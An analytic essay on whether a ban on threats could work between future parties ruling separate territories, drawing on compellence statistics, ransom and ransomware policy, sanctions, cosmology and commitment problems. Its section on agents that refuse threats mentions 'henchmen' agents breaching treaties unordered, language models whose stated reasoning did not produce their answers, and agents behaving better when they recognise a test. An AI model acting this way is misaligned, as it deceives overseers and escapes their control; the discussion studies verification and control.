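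The court's first point would not help Bob if Alice may lawfully mistreat animals in her own territory. Domestic blackmail law forbids some threats to do lawful things, but it operates within states whose courts can decide the hard cases.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its parties to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them, even in self-defence. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the parties condemned all nuclear threats, whether explicit or implicit. But no state that has nuclear weapons has joined, and as *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part II* points out, many states have threatened to use them since 1945. The treaty's members have mostly given up a threat they were in no position to make. A ban on threats of suffering could likewise end up with only Bob and people like him as members.

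### How often states make threats, and how often they work

If the UN Charter's ban on threats had worked, one might expect fewer threats after 1945. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. Political scientists call these *compellent* threats. *Deterrent* threats are meant to keep things as they are.

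His list shows no obvious break in 1945. States made 25 such threats in 1920–24 and even more in 1935–39, when Germany and Japan were expanding, but only six in the late 1920s and early 1950s combined. The average over the whole period was 2.5 a year. The number of states grew from 64 in 1945 to 161 in 1985, so the rate per state may have fallen. The five states that threatened most often were Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and France. All except Japan were permanent members of the Security Council after 1945 and could veto any action against themselves.

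The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41%. Sechser gives no separate figure for the years after 1945, but he compares different kinds of threats.

| Kind of threat | Number of cases | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener had the larger military budget | 163 | 36% |
| Threatener had the smaller military budget | 47 | 60% |
| Only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
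| All other nuclear situations | 177 | 46% |
| Threatener mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50% |
| Threatener did neither | 48 | 13% |

Threats from richer and better-armed states succeeded less often, perhaps because targets fear that giving in to a strong neighbour will invite further demands. Threats accompanied by visible preparation succeeded more often, which fits the idea that threats depend on commitment. Sechser warns that these simple comparisons don't account for other differences between the cases.

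In his dissertation, *Compellence*, Dziubinski (2004) found a much sharper change in a larger database of military disputes going back to 1816. Attempts at compellence rose from about 5 a year before 1946 to about 24 a year afterwards, while the success rate fell from 16.8% to 2.1%. He suggests that the success rate fell because alliances against the Soviet Union first made it easier for states to resist, and a norm against such threats then took hold. He thinks leaders kept making threats because the threats helped them at home.

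If Dziubinski is right, something about the post-war order made threats less successful without making them rarer. But the figures may be misleading. Sechser objects that the dispute database includes border shootings and airspace violations in which nobody demanded anything, and only 6.6% of its disputes since 1918 match a threat on his own list. An incident without a demand can't lead to a concession, so it would look like a failed threat. Later records seem likely to include more such incidents, because there are more states and reporting is better. If they do, part of the fall in success would reflect the change in records, not a change in how often threats worked.

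Sechser leaves out threats made during wars, vague demands, and cases where a state seized something and then threatened anyone who tried to take it back. He counts these last cases as deterrence because the threatener wants to preserve the new situation. This is reasonable for a database, but a treaty with the same rule would reward parties that seize something first and threaten later. Even without a seizure, the two sides may disagree about what is being preserved. American threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s were deterrent if Taiwan was a separate territory to defend, and compellent if the aim was to make China accept its own division.

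The success rate of threats also can't show by itself whether a ban works. If the Charter had stopped only the least promising threats, the remaining ones would succeed more often. If it had encouraged targets to resist, threats would succeed less often. If it had done both, the rate could have stayed the same.

### Why nuclear threats so often fail

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann applied a stricter test to the same list, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener used no force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. After they allowed for factors such as military strength and what was at stake, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that nuclear weapons give a state no advantage in changing another's behaviour.

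Their explanation is that carrying out a nuclear threat would do enormous damage to the threatener's own standing, and few disputes matter enough to make such a threat believable. In 1968, North Korea captured an American naval ship, the *Pueblo*, and ignored an American threat even though releasing the ship would have done North Korea little harm.

One objection is that nuclear-armed states may make explicit threats only in the hardest cases, because weaker states give in earlier when the dispute is minor. The chapter tests this in several ways. Nuclear-armed states' disputes don't seem to have been harder, since only 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands. A model that estimated both whether states would make a threat and whether it would work gave similar results. Downes and Glaser (2024) are less dismissive in *Compelling with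 the Bomb*. They find that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time and think a large nuclear advantage can help if the parties did not account for it at the start of the crisis.

Either way, the record should not reassure Bob much, because a nuclear threat is hard to believe when the threatener would suffer so much by carrying it out, whereas Alice would lose only 1 by mistreating the animals. Even if her threats succeeded only 41% of the time, as on Sechser's list, and she carried out all the others, she would gain about 3.6 on average. Bob would lose about 63, compared with 14.5 when 95% of threats succeeded. A norm that made targets braver without making threateners more cautious could therefore do great harm.

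### The case for allowing some threats

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of war, gives a reason why states may tolerate so many breaches of the ban on threats. A threat can give states a chance to negotiate and so prevent a war. The article also describes the harm threats do. Western powers sent warships into East Asian ports and made rulers sign unequal treaties, and people who concede under threat tend to resent the agreement and break it when they can.

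Ultimatums became less common after 1945, but American governments revived them from 1999 onwards. Some of the failed threats listed in *Standoffs* were meant to stop another state's wrongdoing, such as the demands that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 and that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in 1998. A ban without an exception for such threats would protect aggressors. But if every party may judge for itself when a threat is justified, the ban will restrain only those already inclined to keep it.

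Parties with separate territories would face the same difficulty. Suppose Bob said he would cut off Alice's access to a shared project unless she stopped mistreating animals, and Alice said she would treat the animals even worse if he did. Each could describe their own threat as defensive. The sample clause's exception for defence is narrower than this, but the parties would be under pressure to stretch it.

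### Ransoms for kidnap victims

Rules against paying ransoms try to remove the incentive to make threats by restricting how the people threatened can respond. The United States and Britain have long had a policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while other governments have been more willing to negotiate.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they gave in to kidnappers. They modelled the number of kidnappings over time, letting the average rate jump at particular dates so as not to mistake a sudden change in conditions for an effect of concessions. They found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*,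 had already found that past concessions produced more new kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

These results support the usual argument for refusing to pay ransoms, but countries were not randomly assigned to pay or refuse. A militant group that gains territory may find it easier both to collect ransoms and to kidnap more people, even if the ransoms do not lead to more kidnappings. Kidnappers may also choose victims from countries they expect to pay.

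Secret payments also make the effect of concessions hard to estimate. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a 2014 *New York Times* investigation which found that European governments had paid al Qaeda and its affiliates at least $125 million, although most of them officially denied it. If researchers record secret payers as having refused, the results of paying and refusing will look more alike than they are, and the true effect of concessions could be larger than estimated.

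The United States' refusal to pay ransoms hasn't kept Americans safe. They were the most frequently kidnapped nationality, with 84 victims since 2001. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a release from his university, Todd Sandler says that groups still seize Americans and Britons for publicity, but that there would have been many more American victims if the United States had paid. *Four Myths About Ransoms* concludes instead from similar cases that a strict policy protects no one and makes it harder to bring hostages home. It gives the example of Hervé Gourdel, a French hostage whose captors killed him on video although they could probably have obtained a large ransom.

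Both explanations may be partly right, since refusing can deter kidnappers who want money but not those who value the killing itself.

### Why families and governments answer differently

The estimates also help to explain why a government may refuse when a family would pay. Suppose Bob's concession affected later threats against him as much as concessions affected kidnappings. By conceding to Alice, he saves 90. If he goes on conceding, he loses 10 to each extra threat, so he is worse off only if his first concession brings more than nine extra threats. With an 87% increase, that would require more than ten later threats that he would have faced even without conceding, and with a 64% increase, more than 14.

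A government with citizens all over the world may well expect to face many more kidnappings, but a family with one kidnapped child doesn't. Most of the harm from the family's payment falls on strangers.

In 1991, after years of kidnappings for ransom, Italy required prosecutors to freeze the assets of victims and their close relatives so that the family couldn't pay. Kidnappers had taken dozens of people a year in the late 1970s, but only a few a year by the late 1990s. Supporters of the law can cite this decline, though much of it came before 1991, as police broke up many gangs and organised criminals found drugs more profitable.

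Recorded kidnappings may also have fallen more than actual kidnappings. Families that expected the state to freeze their money had a reason not to report a kidnapping, or to borrow from friends before the police found out. Judges could also authorise a payment to help an investigation, so kidnappers could still hope for money. The Italian experience is consistent with the view that freezing assets works, but we can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes at the time.

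### Ransomware

Hackers who use *ransomware* lock up an organisation's data and demand payment to release it, often threatening to publish it as well. Britain already bans its government departments from paying. In January 2025 it consulted on extending the ban to all public bodies and to the owners and operators of critical national infrastructure (Taylor Wessing, *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*). The government confirmed on 22 July 2025 that it would go ahead (Leiu 2025, *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector*). But Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, published in February 2026, still describes the wider ban as a proposal, so there are no results to judge.

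The consultation also covered a duty to report attacks and a system for preventing payments by other victims. The duty to report would help researchers as well as police, because nobody can tell whether a payment ban works without knowing how many people paid before it.

In the United States, North Carolina has banned its public bodies from paying ransoms to hackers since 2021, and Florida since 2022. It is hard to tell whether these bans have reduced attacks. Many hackers spread their software widely and learn whom they have hit only afterwards, so a particular target's refusal to pay can't deter them.

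The best-known objection to partial bans is that attackers may switch to targets the ban doesn't cover. Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom* warns that private firms outside the British ban may become more of a target. If hackers moved from hospitals to shops, attacks on hospitals would fall and the ban would seem to work, although the total number of attacks might not change. A study of such a ban would have to count attacks on everyone the hackers could reach, including those in other countries.

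### What would be different with separate territories

A universal rule against conceding should cause less displacement, because threateners would have no unprotected group to turn to. But getting everyone to follow it would be hard, and one party willing to concede could be enough to keep threats against the animals worthwhile. A hospital that refuses to pay at least makes hackers less interested in hospitals, but Bob's refusal does not protect the animals if someone else will concede.

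Kidnappers also have to capture someone. Governments can make kidnapping harder by warning travellers, guarding embassies and attempting rescues, whether or not anyone pays ransoms. Alice already controls the animals, so Bob would have to rely more on rules about threats and payments than governments do.

Bans on ransom payments depend on a government that can freeze a bank account or prosecute a hospital manager for paying. Parties that each ruled their own galaxies would have no such government above them unless they created one. In this respect they would be more like states under the UN Charter, which have kept the ban on threats in place for 80 years without agreeing to enforce it against the strongest states.

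## Detecting and punishing a breach

States have often broken the UN Charter's ban on threats and faced no consequences, so a ban between territories would need better policing. Threats should be easier to detect than smuggling, because a threatener has to convince at least one person that the threat is real, and that person has good reason to resent it.

### Evidence of a threat

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, confirm that a threatener who cannot bind herself gets nothing from a threat that would leave her worse off if she carried it out. Alice therefore has to show Bob that she is committed, and the evidence she shows him might also convince a judge. If she builds a machine that will harm the animals unless it receives 10 units of resources, its program contains that condition. If she makes a deposit that she will forfeit by backing down, whoever holds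 it knows the terms.

Some targets take the evidence to the police at once. Ginsburg and Shechtman recount in *Blackmail* (1993) that the garage owner in the 1926 motor-trade case gave the police the association's letter, and a jury convicted the official who had sent it.

Targets who pay often keep quiet. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) points out that when people are blackmailed over a secret, they fear that a prosecution will reveal it and cause the harm they paid to avoid. Hiding the victim's name in court can help, but it wouldn't help Bob, because Alice could guess who had reported her and harm the animals. Inspectors would have to secure the animals before she learned of the report. Punishing people who pay gives them another reason to keep quiet. An English statute of 1601 made paying blackmail a felony punishable by death, which is unlikely to have encouraged victims to come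 forward.

The ban should therefore work without the target's testimony. In English law, according to e-lawresources' *The Law of Blackmail*, someone who posts a demand has made it at that moment, even if nobody reads it. A similar rule would let inspectors act on a message they found in Alice's records. They could also look for the payment, since an unexplained gift of 10 units would stand out, but Alice would probably disguise it by telling Bob to buy something worthless from her.

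She could also give Bob a proof that convinces only him. Suppose she proves that either her machine is armed or she knows Bob's secret digital key, without revealing which. Bob knows she doesn't have his key, so he concludes that the machine is armed. A judge can't conclude this, because Bob has the key and could have made the proof himself. Cryptographers have known how to construct such proofs since the 1990s. In response, the parties could keep their keys in devices that can't make such proofs, so that any such proof Bob holds must have come from someone else. Inspectors could still find the machine.

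Outlawing private proofs altogether would be a mistake, because they have honest uses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends related methods that would let an AI agent show that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance.

Hints are harder to deal with. An English statute of 1722 punished people who sent anonymous letters demanding money or venison. As Ginsburg and Shechtman explain, Parliament dropped the demand requirement in 1754 because criminals were sending letters that threatened murder or arson without asking for anything. Courts today can treat conduct as a demand. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information service, gives the example of someone who causes trouble at a shop when asking for protection money.

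A judge can interpret a hint much as Bob can, but Bob needs far less certainty to act. He will concede 10 units to avoid a harm of 100 if he thinks its chance is above one in ten. A hint that puts the chance at one in five is therefore enough to make him concede, but much too weak to convict Alice. If the harm were 1,000, he would concede at any chance above one in 100. The worse the threatened harm, the less evidence Alice has to create, which seems the most serious weakness in the idea that a credible threat provides enough evidence to convict its maker. The parties could at least let weak evidence trigger an inspection and keep penalties for cases they can prove.

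Alice might also build a facility that could hold a billion animals in misery and say nothing. The sample clause covers preparations made to win a concession, but that purpose would be hard to prove because a large building has many uses. By Shavell and Spier's reasoning, the building alone shouldn't frighten Bob, since using it would still leave Alice worse off. He has reason to worry if it will start automatically or if Alice has come to enjoy cruelty. Inspectors could therefore look for triggers, meaning any system in which the treatment of the animals depends on what another party does, but that wouldn't show whether Alice enjoys cruelty.

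Arms-control treaties such as START limited the weapons themselves and relied on satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. A ban on threats could also limit facilities that have few uses other than causing harm. That would make the ban easier to police, but Alice would give up some of the freedom within her own territory that made it acceptable to her.

### How large the sanction must be

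Suppose Bob would concede and the parties detect 30% of breaches. Alice gains 10 by threatening him and loses the sanction *S* three times in ten, so on average she gets 10 − 0.3*S*. The threat stops being worthwhile when *S* is above 10/0.3, or about 33. If Bob concedes with probability *q* and the parties detect a share *d* of threats, the sanction must exceed

(11*q* − 1)/*d*

If a convicted Alice must also return the 10 that Bob paid, she keeps it only if she isn't caught. When the chance of catching her is 30%, the sanction on top of the repayment must exceed 10 × 0.7/0.3, or about 23, to deter her. The table shows the smallest sanction that does so.

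| Share of threats detected | Bob always concedes | Bob always concedes, and Alice must also repay him | Bob concedes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| 30% | 33 | 23 | 15 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

Detection will probably depend on how Bob responds. If he refuses and Alice harms the animals, he has no reason to stay silent. Suppose the parties detect 90% of the threats he refuses but only 10% of those he gives in to. To deter Alice, the sanction must exceed 67.5 if he gives in 95% of the time, but only 9 if he gives in half the time. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from victims who give in and stay silent, so making it safer for them to talk would help a great deal.

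No sanction can take more than Alice has. If the others could take 100 units from her and caught her 30% of the time, they could deter demands of up to 30. She would run a greater risk if she threatened many people. If she threatened 20 people and each had an independent 30% chance of exposing her, at least one almost certainly would. One sanction slightly above 200 would then be enough to deter 20 demands of 10.

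The parties wouldn't have to seize anything if each had deposited resources with a neutral holder when it signed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents. The company that provides an agent puts money behind a list of promises about what the agent will do. A user who notices a breach asks a verifier to check the agent's logs, and receives the money if the verifier confirms it. When the researchers made agents keep structured records of users' permissions and of security-relevant actions, the system detected violations in 79.8% of the runs that contained them. At that rate, a sanction of about 12.5 would deter Alice, but she would be trying hard to leave no record, which could lower the rate.

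The penalty should also rise if Alice carries out her threat. If it were the same either way, she would have less reason to hold back once the others had caught her making it.

### Why a sanction is not another threat

A sanction is itself a conditional harm, so the sample clause has to exempt it. But a carelessly worded exemption would let Alice harm animals and call it punishment for something Bob had done.

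*The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (Daniel Farrell, 1990) derives a limited right to punish from self-defence. On this view, if a wrongdoer forces you to choose between harming him and being harmed, you may harm him, as long as the harm is roughly proportional. This justifies some punishment, because an unpunished attack may encourage others, and the attacker is responsible for that. It doesn't justify punishing him to make yourself safer than you were before he attacked.

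One way to justify more punishment is to justify the warning first. Farrell describes an imaginary device that retaliates against anyone who attacks its owner, and that the owner can't switch off for some time. Announcing it harms nobody and deprives would-be attackers of nothing they had a right to. Some writers, including Quinn (1985) in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, think ordinary threats of punishment are justified similarly. Farrell disagrees, because the device retaliates without any further decision by its owner, while someone who made an ordinary threat must still choose to inflict the harm.

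A bond that Alice forfeits automatically resembles the device, and she agreed to it when she signed. Her consent makes the sanction easier to justify but doesn't close the loophole. The parties can close it by limiting what a sanction may be. If the exemption covers only the loss of resources, in amounts fixed beforehand and taken after a verdict, nobody can pass off cruelty to animals as enforcement, whatever motive they claim.

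International law has a comparable limit on *countermeasures*, the otherwise unlawful steps a state may take against another that has broken its obligations. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) forbid countermeasures that breach the ban on force, fundamental human rights or humanitarian rules against reprisals. According to a United Nations commentary, countermeasures are meant to induce the offending state to comply. A ban on threats would need to do more than that, because if Alice only had to stop and repay Bob when caught, she would still profit from every threat that nobody noticed.

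Taking resources has other advantages. A sanction that caused suffering would add to the harm the ban is meant to prevent whenever it failed to deter someone. Judges can return resources if they rule wrongly. Alice cares about nothing beyond her territory except acquiring more of it, so resources are what she would least like to lose. The fine could still hurt those who live under her, for example if she responded by feeding the animals less. A bond avoids most of this danger because nobody's food depends on it.

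### Judges and false accusations

Leaving punishment to the victim would be dangerous. In the $10,000 version of the story, Alice risks $500 to gain $1,000, so her threat is worthwhile if Bob concedes more than one time in three. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she carries out her threat, she needs him to concede more than 71% of the time. But his retaliation destroys another $3,000 each time she carries out a threat. Baumann also warns that preparing to retaliate may look exactly like preparing to threaten.

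A court made up of the parties would be biased. Those who share Bob's values would be eager to convict, while those who care only about their own territory would gain from weak enforcement. Forethought suggests that an AI could arbitrate if the parties agree beforehand on the model, the wording of the question and tests of its fairness. It acknowledges that the parties would have to negotiate over the model and the wording. They should probably settle this when they sign, before they know who will be accused.

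The accused party also needs protection from an accuser who keeps asking until he gets the verdict he wants. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers a solution for deals between AI agents. When they sign, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model and prompt. They record its first verdict, so anyone who asks the same question again about the same evidence gets the same answer.

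Bob might forge a threat from his rival Alice in order to ruin her. Receiving her fine would give him another reason to do it, so he should get back only what he lost, and the rest should go to a fund that neither he nor the judges control. Fining accusers whenever an accusation fails would also discourage forgery, but it would silence honest accusers. If Bob had really lost 10 units and had a 30% chance of recovering them, he would keep quiet whenever the fine for failing was more than about 4.3 units. Penalizing only accusations shown to be fabricated seems better.

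Mistaken convictions are unfair and also weaken deterrence. Suppose Alice would face a 5% chance of conviction even if she threatened nobody. Making the threat then adds only 25 percentage points to her risk, so the sanction must exceed 40 instead of 33 to deter her. At a sanction of 40, an innocent party would lose 2 on average, a large part of the 5.05 that the ban is worth to each of two exposed parties.

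The philosopher David Boonin has objected that if self-defence justifies punishment, it would also justify punishing the innocent. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, argues that a suitable version of the theory avoids this problem. Parties to a ban can reply more simply that everyone who signs accepts the procedure and its known risk of error, but this reply works only if they have an honest estimate of that risk.

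### Agents that refuse to make threats

Detection would matter less if Alice's agents refused to make threats for her. A party that controlled galaxies would probably act mostly through AI systems, and other parties could ask to inspect them. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AIs may be able to bind the agents they deploy to instructions that others can audit. An auditor could then search for instructions to cause harm unless another party makes a concession.

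Alice and Bob could also act through programs that read each other's code, as in the renegotiation scheme. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that two such programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Bob could submit a program that renounces threats only if the other player's program does the same. If Alice were also exposed to threats, she would have good reason to do the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early versions of this approach were brittle because they required an exact match between the programs. It also cites work showing that the ability to simulate other agents can make new threats possible.

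*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a system that checks each of an agent's acts, regardless of its intentions. The parties write their terms in a formal language, and the agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, where it can affect the world only through approved tools. Before it uses a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the step will respect the terms in every case the contract's model allows. A small program checks the proof, and nothing happens if the proof fails. In one example, a travel agency's AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that the hotel has the required rating, so the booking fails.

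Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even if the agent is hostile. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do. They also have to write the right terms, which is the main difficulty for a ban on threats. The sample clause depends on motive, which the Airlock doesn't detect. A cruder term might forbid any program or message that makes a harmful act conditional on a payment. It would not cover manufactured preferences, and the parties would need an expert to decide which acts were harmful.

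Unbreakable contracts could also make Alice's threats credible. But she would have to state the threat in formal terms, so any Airlock host who had signed the ban could recognise it and refuse to run the contract.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that could apply less exact language. They would obey their government unless an instruction breached a chosen treaty. Before acting, such an agent would identify the relevant provision and consider plausible readings of it. If the provision were still unclear, it could consult the rulings of a body attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the act was a breach and refuse if that chance was too high. It could apply a motive test, at least to the motives it knew about.

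It would also deal with what the article calls "henchmen", agents that break a treaty for their government's benefit without orders. If one of Alice's agents extorted Bob, she could truthfully deny having ordered this. Human officials sometimes refuse such work or leak it to the press, but an agent loyal only to Alice would have less reason to do either.

For any of this to reassure Bob, he would need to know that Alice's agents were really running on the instructions she published. The Airlock relies on *remote attestation*, in which hardware certifies what software it is running. Bob would also want to know whether an agent's stated reasoning had produced its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which language models described the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it. An agent might also favour readings of the treaty that suited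 Alice.

The parties could test the agents on many cases until everyone accepted the answers, without examining the reasoning behind them. This is probably the more practical approach, but an agent that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

Checking that Alice has declared everything is the hardest part. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether a treaty should bind only a government's own agents or every agent in its territory. A ban on threats would need to bind all of them, since Alice could otherwise have a private company make the threat. Even then, one uninspected machine in a hidden workshop would be enough to threaten the animals.

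Forethought raises a similar problem about systems that would punish their own side for breaking a deal. The other side still has to verify that the system does what its owner claims. One solution Forethought considers is an enforcer that the parties build together and place under the control of AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. In the past, any institution strong enough to enforce a treaty between great powers would also have been the most valuable target to capture. Forethought hopes that joint design could make an AI enforcer tamper-proof and easy to verify. But to find Alice's hidden workshop, the enforcer would need access to everywhere she could build one, and parties who divided territory to have secure borders may not agree to that.

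## Whether the ban would last once territories are divided

Once Alice has her territory, she will keep the ban only if breaking it would lose her more than she would gain, or if she has built her institutions so that they can't break it. Distance complicates enforcement, because a sanction from one galaxy may take millions of years to reach another.

### Sanctions that arrive late

Suppose Alice can gain *g* once by threatening Bob, and the other parties respond by cutting off trade, which loses her *s* a year for ever. The loss begins *T* years after her gain. If she discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, meaning that she cares less about a loss the longer she has to wait for it, the sanction deters her when

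*g* ≤ *s* · exp(−*rT*)/*r*

A permanent loss of *s* a year, starting today, is as bad for her as losing *s*/*r* at once. The exponential term discounts this sum for the delay. The table shows the largest gain that the sanction can deter, as a multiple of the yearly loss.

| Delay | Discount rate of 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 1,000 years | 0.005 | 368 | 9,048 |
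| 5,000 years | Practically 0 | 7 | 6,065 |

At the middle rate, a sanction that starts after 10 years needs to be about 0.01 a year to deter a demand of 10. One that starts after 5,000 years needs to be about 1.5 a year. These figures assume that the others always catch Alice. If they caught her 30% of the time, every multiple would fall to 30% of its value.

Alice's patience therefore matters a lot, and Forethought gives a reason to expect more patience over time. People who don't discount the future save more and may have more children, so their share of all resources tends to grow. The ban would be easier to enforce if they held most of the power. Forethought adds that patient people can have misguided values, and that they may not have time to become dominant if the major decisions are made early.

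The table overstates the problem of distance, because distance also delays Alice's gain. If Bob lives 1,000 light years away, her threat takes 1,000 years to reach him, and his concession takes at least another 1,000 to come back. If he cuts off trade instead, she feels that loss at the same time as she would have received the concession. Discounting reduces both by the same proportion, so only the extra delay between the concession and the sanction matters.

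Suppose Bob concedes but reports Alice to Carol, and all three live 1,000 light years from one another. The concession reaches Alice after 2,000 years and Carol's sanction after 3,000. The extra delay is 1,000 years, so the multiple is 368, rather than the 50 that a 3,000-year delay would give. If Carol lived on the straight line between Alice and Bob, there would be no extra delay.

A bond works even better if someone near Alice holds it. If inspectors notice the threat as she sends it, she forfeits the bond 2,000 years before any concession could arrive. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a concession of 10 in 2,000 years is worth about 1.35 to her today, so a bond of 1.4 would deter her.

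Slow detection and slow courts are more dangerous than distance. A threatener's agents abroad could also weaken the ban. If Alice keeps a trading post beside Bob, her staff can collect his concession within a year, while a sanction has to travel to her home. The other parties should therefore be able to seize the post.

### Close, slow and lost contact

Parties around neighbouring stars would be in *close contact*, with messages between them taking years or decades. The ban would work for them much as it would on one planet.

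Parties in different galaxies would be in *slow contact*. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a question and its answer would take about five million years. If Alice discounted the future at 0.1% a year, a concession that far off would be worth practically nothing to her, and she wouldn't bother to demand it. She would bother only if she discounted at something like one part in ten million a year. The multiple would then be about 7.8 million, even if the sanction came 2.5 million years after the concession. So most of the people whom a late sanction would fail to deter wouldn't make demands over such distances.

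Some parties will eventually lose contact. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth now can never reach anything more than 16.5 billion light years away, and no reply can return from beyond 8.2 billion. Fewer galaxies lie within either limit as time passes. In about 150 billion years, each group held together by gravity will be cut off from the others, beginning what Ord calls the *era of isolation*.

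*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) calculates how many messages two places could exchange before they lose contact, if each replies as soon as it hears from the other. The times in the table are based on present distances and will lengthen as space expands.

| Where the other party lives | Light years from the Milky Way | Time for a question and answer | Messages before contact ends |
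|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million years | No limit |
| NGC 300, a galaxy just outside our group | 6 million | 12 million years | About 2,770 |
| The IC 342 group | 11 million | 22 million years | About 1,510 |
| The Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | 460 million years | About 70 |

Gravity binds the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, including Andromeda and the Milky Way, so contact between them will always be possible. A ban among their inhabitants would therefore have to last as long as the inhabitants do.

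Once contact ends, Alice can't deliver a threat, collect a concession or learn whether Bob refused, so she can't extract anything from him by ordinary means. Some writers on cooperation between civilisations that can never meet think agents might influence one another just by predicting each other's reasoning. If these writers are right, some pressure could survive isolation. Inspectors and sanctions couldn't stop it, so Bob's only protection would be a policy of refusing.

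The period just before isolation may be the most dangerous. Ord expects most computation to happen, and most lives to be possible, in the era of isolation, because computers could do far more with the same energy in a colder universe. Alice's last threat could therefore be about what she will do throughout that era. Bob's concession might still reach her when Carol's sanction no longer could. But Bob could ignore the threat unless Alice had built something that would carry it out without her. Inspectors would need to look for such devices well before the last messages, and a bond held by someone inside Alice's own group would still work after the other groups were out of reach.

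All of this depends on the standard model of cosmology, which Ord says is not settled. If the accelerating expansion turned out to be a measurement error, or weakened enough, contact would not have to end. If the acceleration grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, also leaves open whether strong gravitational effects could carry information across these apparent limits. A treaty should probably not set an expiry date based on present estimates.

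### When the balance of power changes

A party that stays in contact may still become too powerful for the ban to hold it. States sometimes fight even when both would prefer a settlement, and one explanation is that nobody can hold them to it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that this can cause war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims perfectly and those aims never change. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several failures of this kind to a single cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

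Suppose Alice and Bob share a yearly income, and a war would destroy a fifth of it for good and give the rest to the winner. Bob has a 70% chance of winning now, but only a 30% chance after Alice makes a sudden advance that both can foresee. If he fights now, he can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the income. After the advance, Alice could expect 56% from a war, so she would accept no less, and he would keep at most 44%. Even if she offered him the entire income until then, with a discount rate of 0.1% a year he would do better to fight now if her advance were less than about 240 years away. She would promise not to use her new strength, but he would have no reason to believe her.

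A ban on threats has the same weakness. Suppose Alice would lose 0.02 a year if the others stopped trading with her, starting 10 years after a breach. That loss deters her from breaching the ban for any gain up to 19.8. If she learns to supply half of what she used to buy, the limit falls to 9.9, and using a threat to demand 10 becomes worthwhile. The others can foresee this, so they may try to weaken her while they still can. A slower change would give them time to find new sanctions, such as a larger bond.

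Concessions can shift power too. Powell cites the bargain over Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis as one that affected the two sides' strength in later bargaining. If Alice spends what she takes from Bob on becoming self-sufficient, each successful threat makes the next one harder to punish.

Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring an opponent forever may use more resources than trying once to remove the danger. If Bob spends 0.01 a year on inspecting Alice, the present value of that spending is 10 at a discount rate of 0.1%, but 100 at a rate of 0.01%. Patience therefore makes Bob more willing to fight a war that would end the inspections, even though it also makes sanctions more effective.

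Slow contact adds to the danger because each side sees the other as it used to be. Fearon shows that mistakes about strength can matter a great deal even at short range. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's error, because Russia had no reason to believe its announcements and explaining its plans might have ruined them. Parties whose news of each other is a million years old would make such errors more easily and find them harder to correct.

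### Attack and defence over long distances

Changes in power matter less if nobody can use it to conquer others. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), a blog post, considers a war between two equally advanced civilisations that each control a galaxy and can't break the known laws of physics. Its author, who is not a physicist, compares three kinds of weapon.

- A powerful laser would arrive without warning, but the information used to aim it would be five million years old. It could hit stars and planets but would mostly miss habitats that keep changing course.
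- Very fast projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but a defender would have time to see them and would only need to nudge them off course.
- Invasion ships would have to brake for thousands of years, which any defender would notice.

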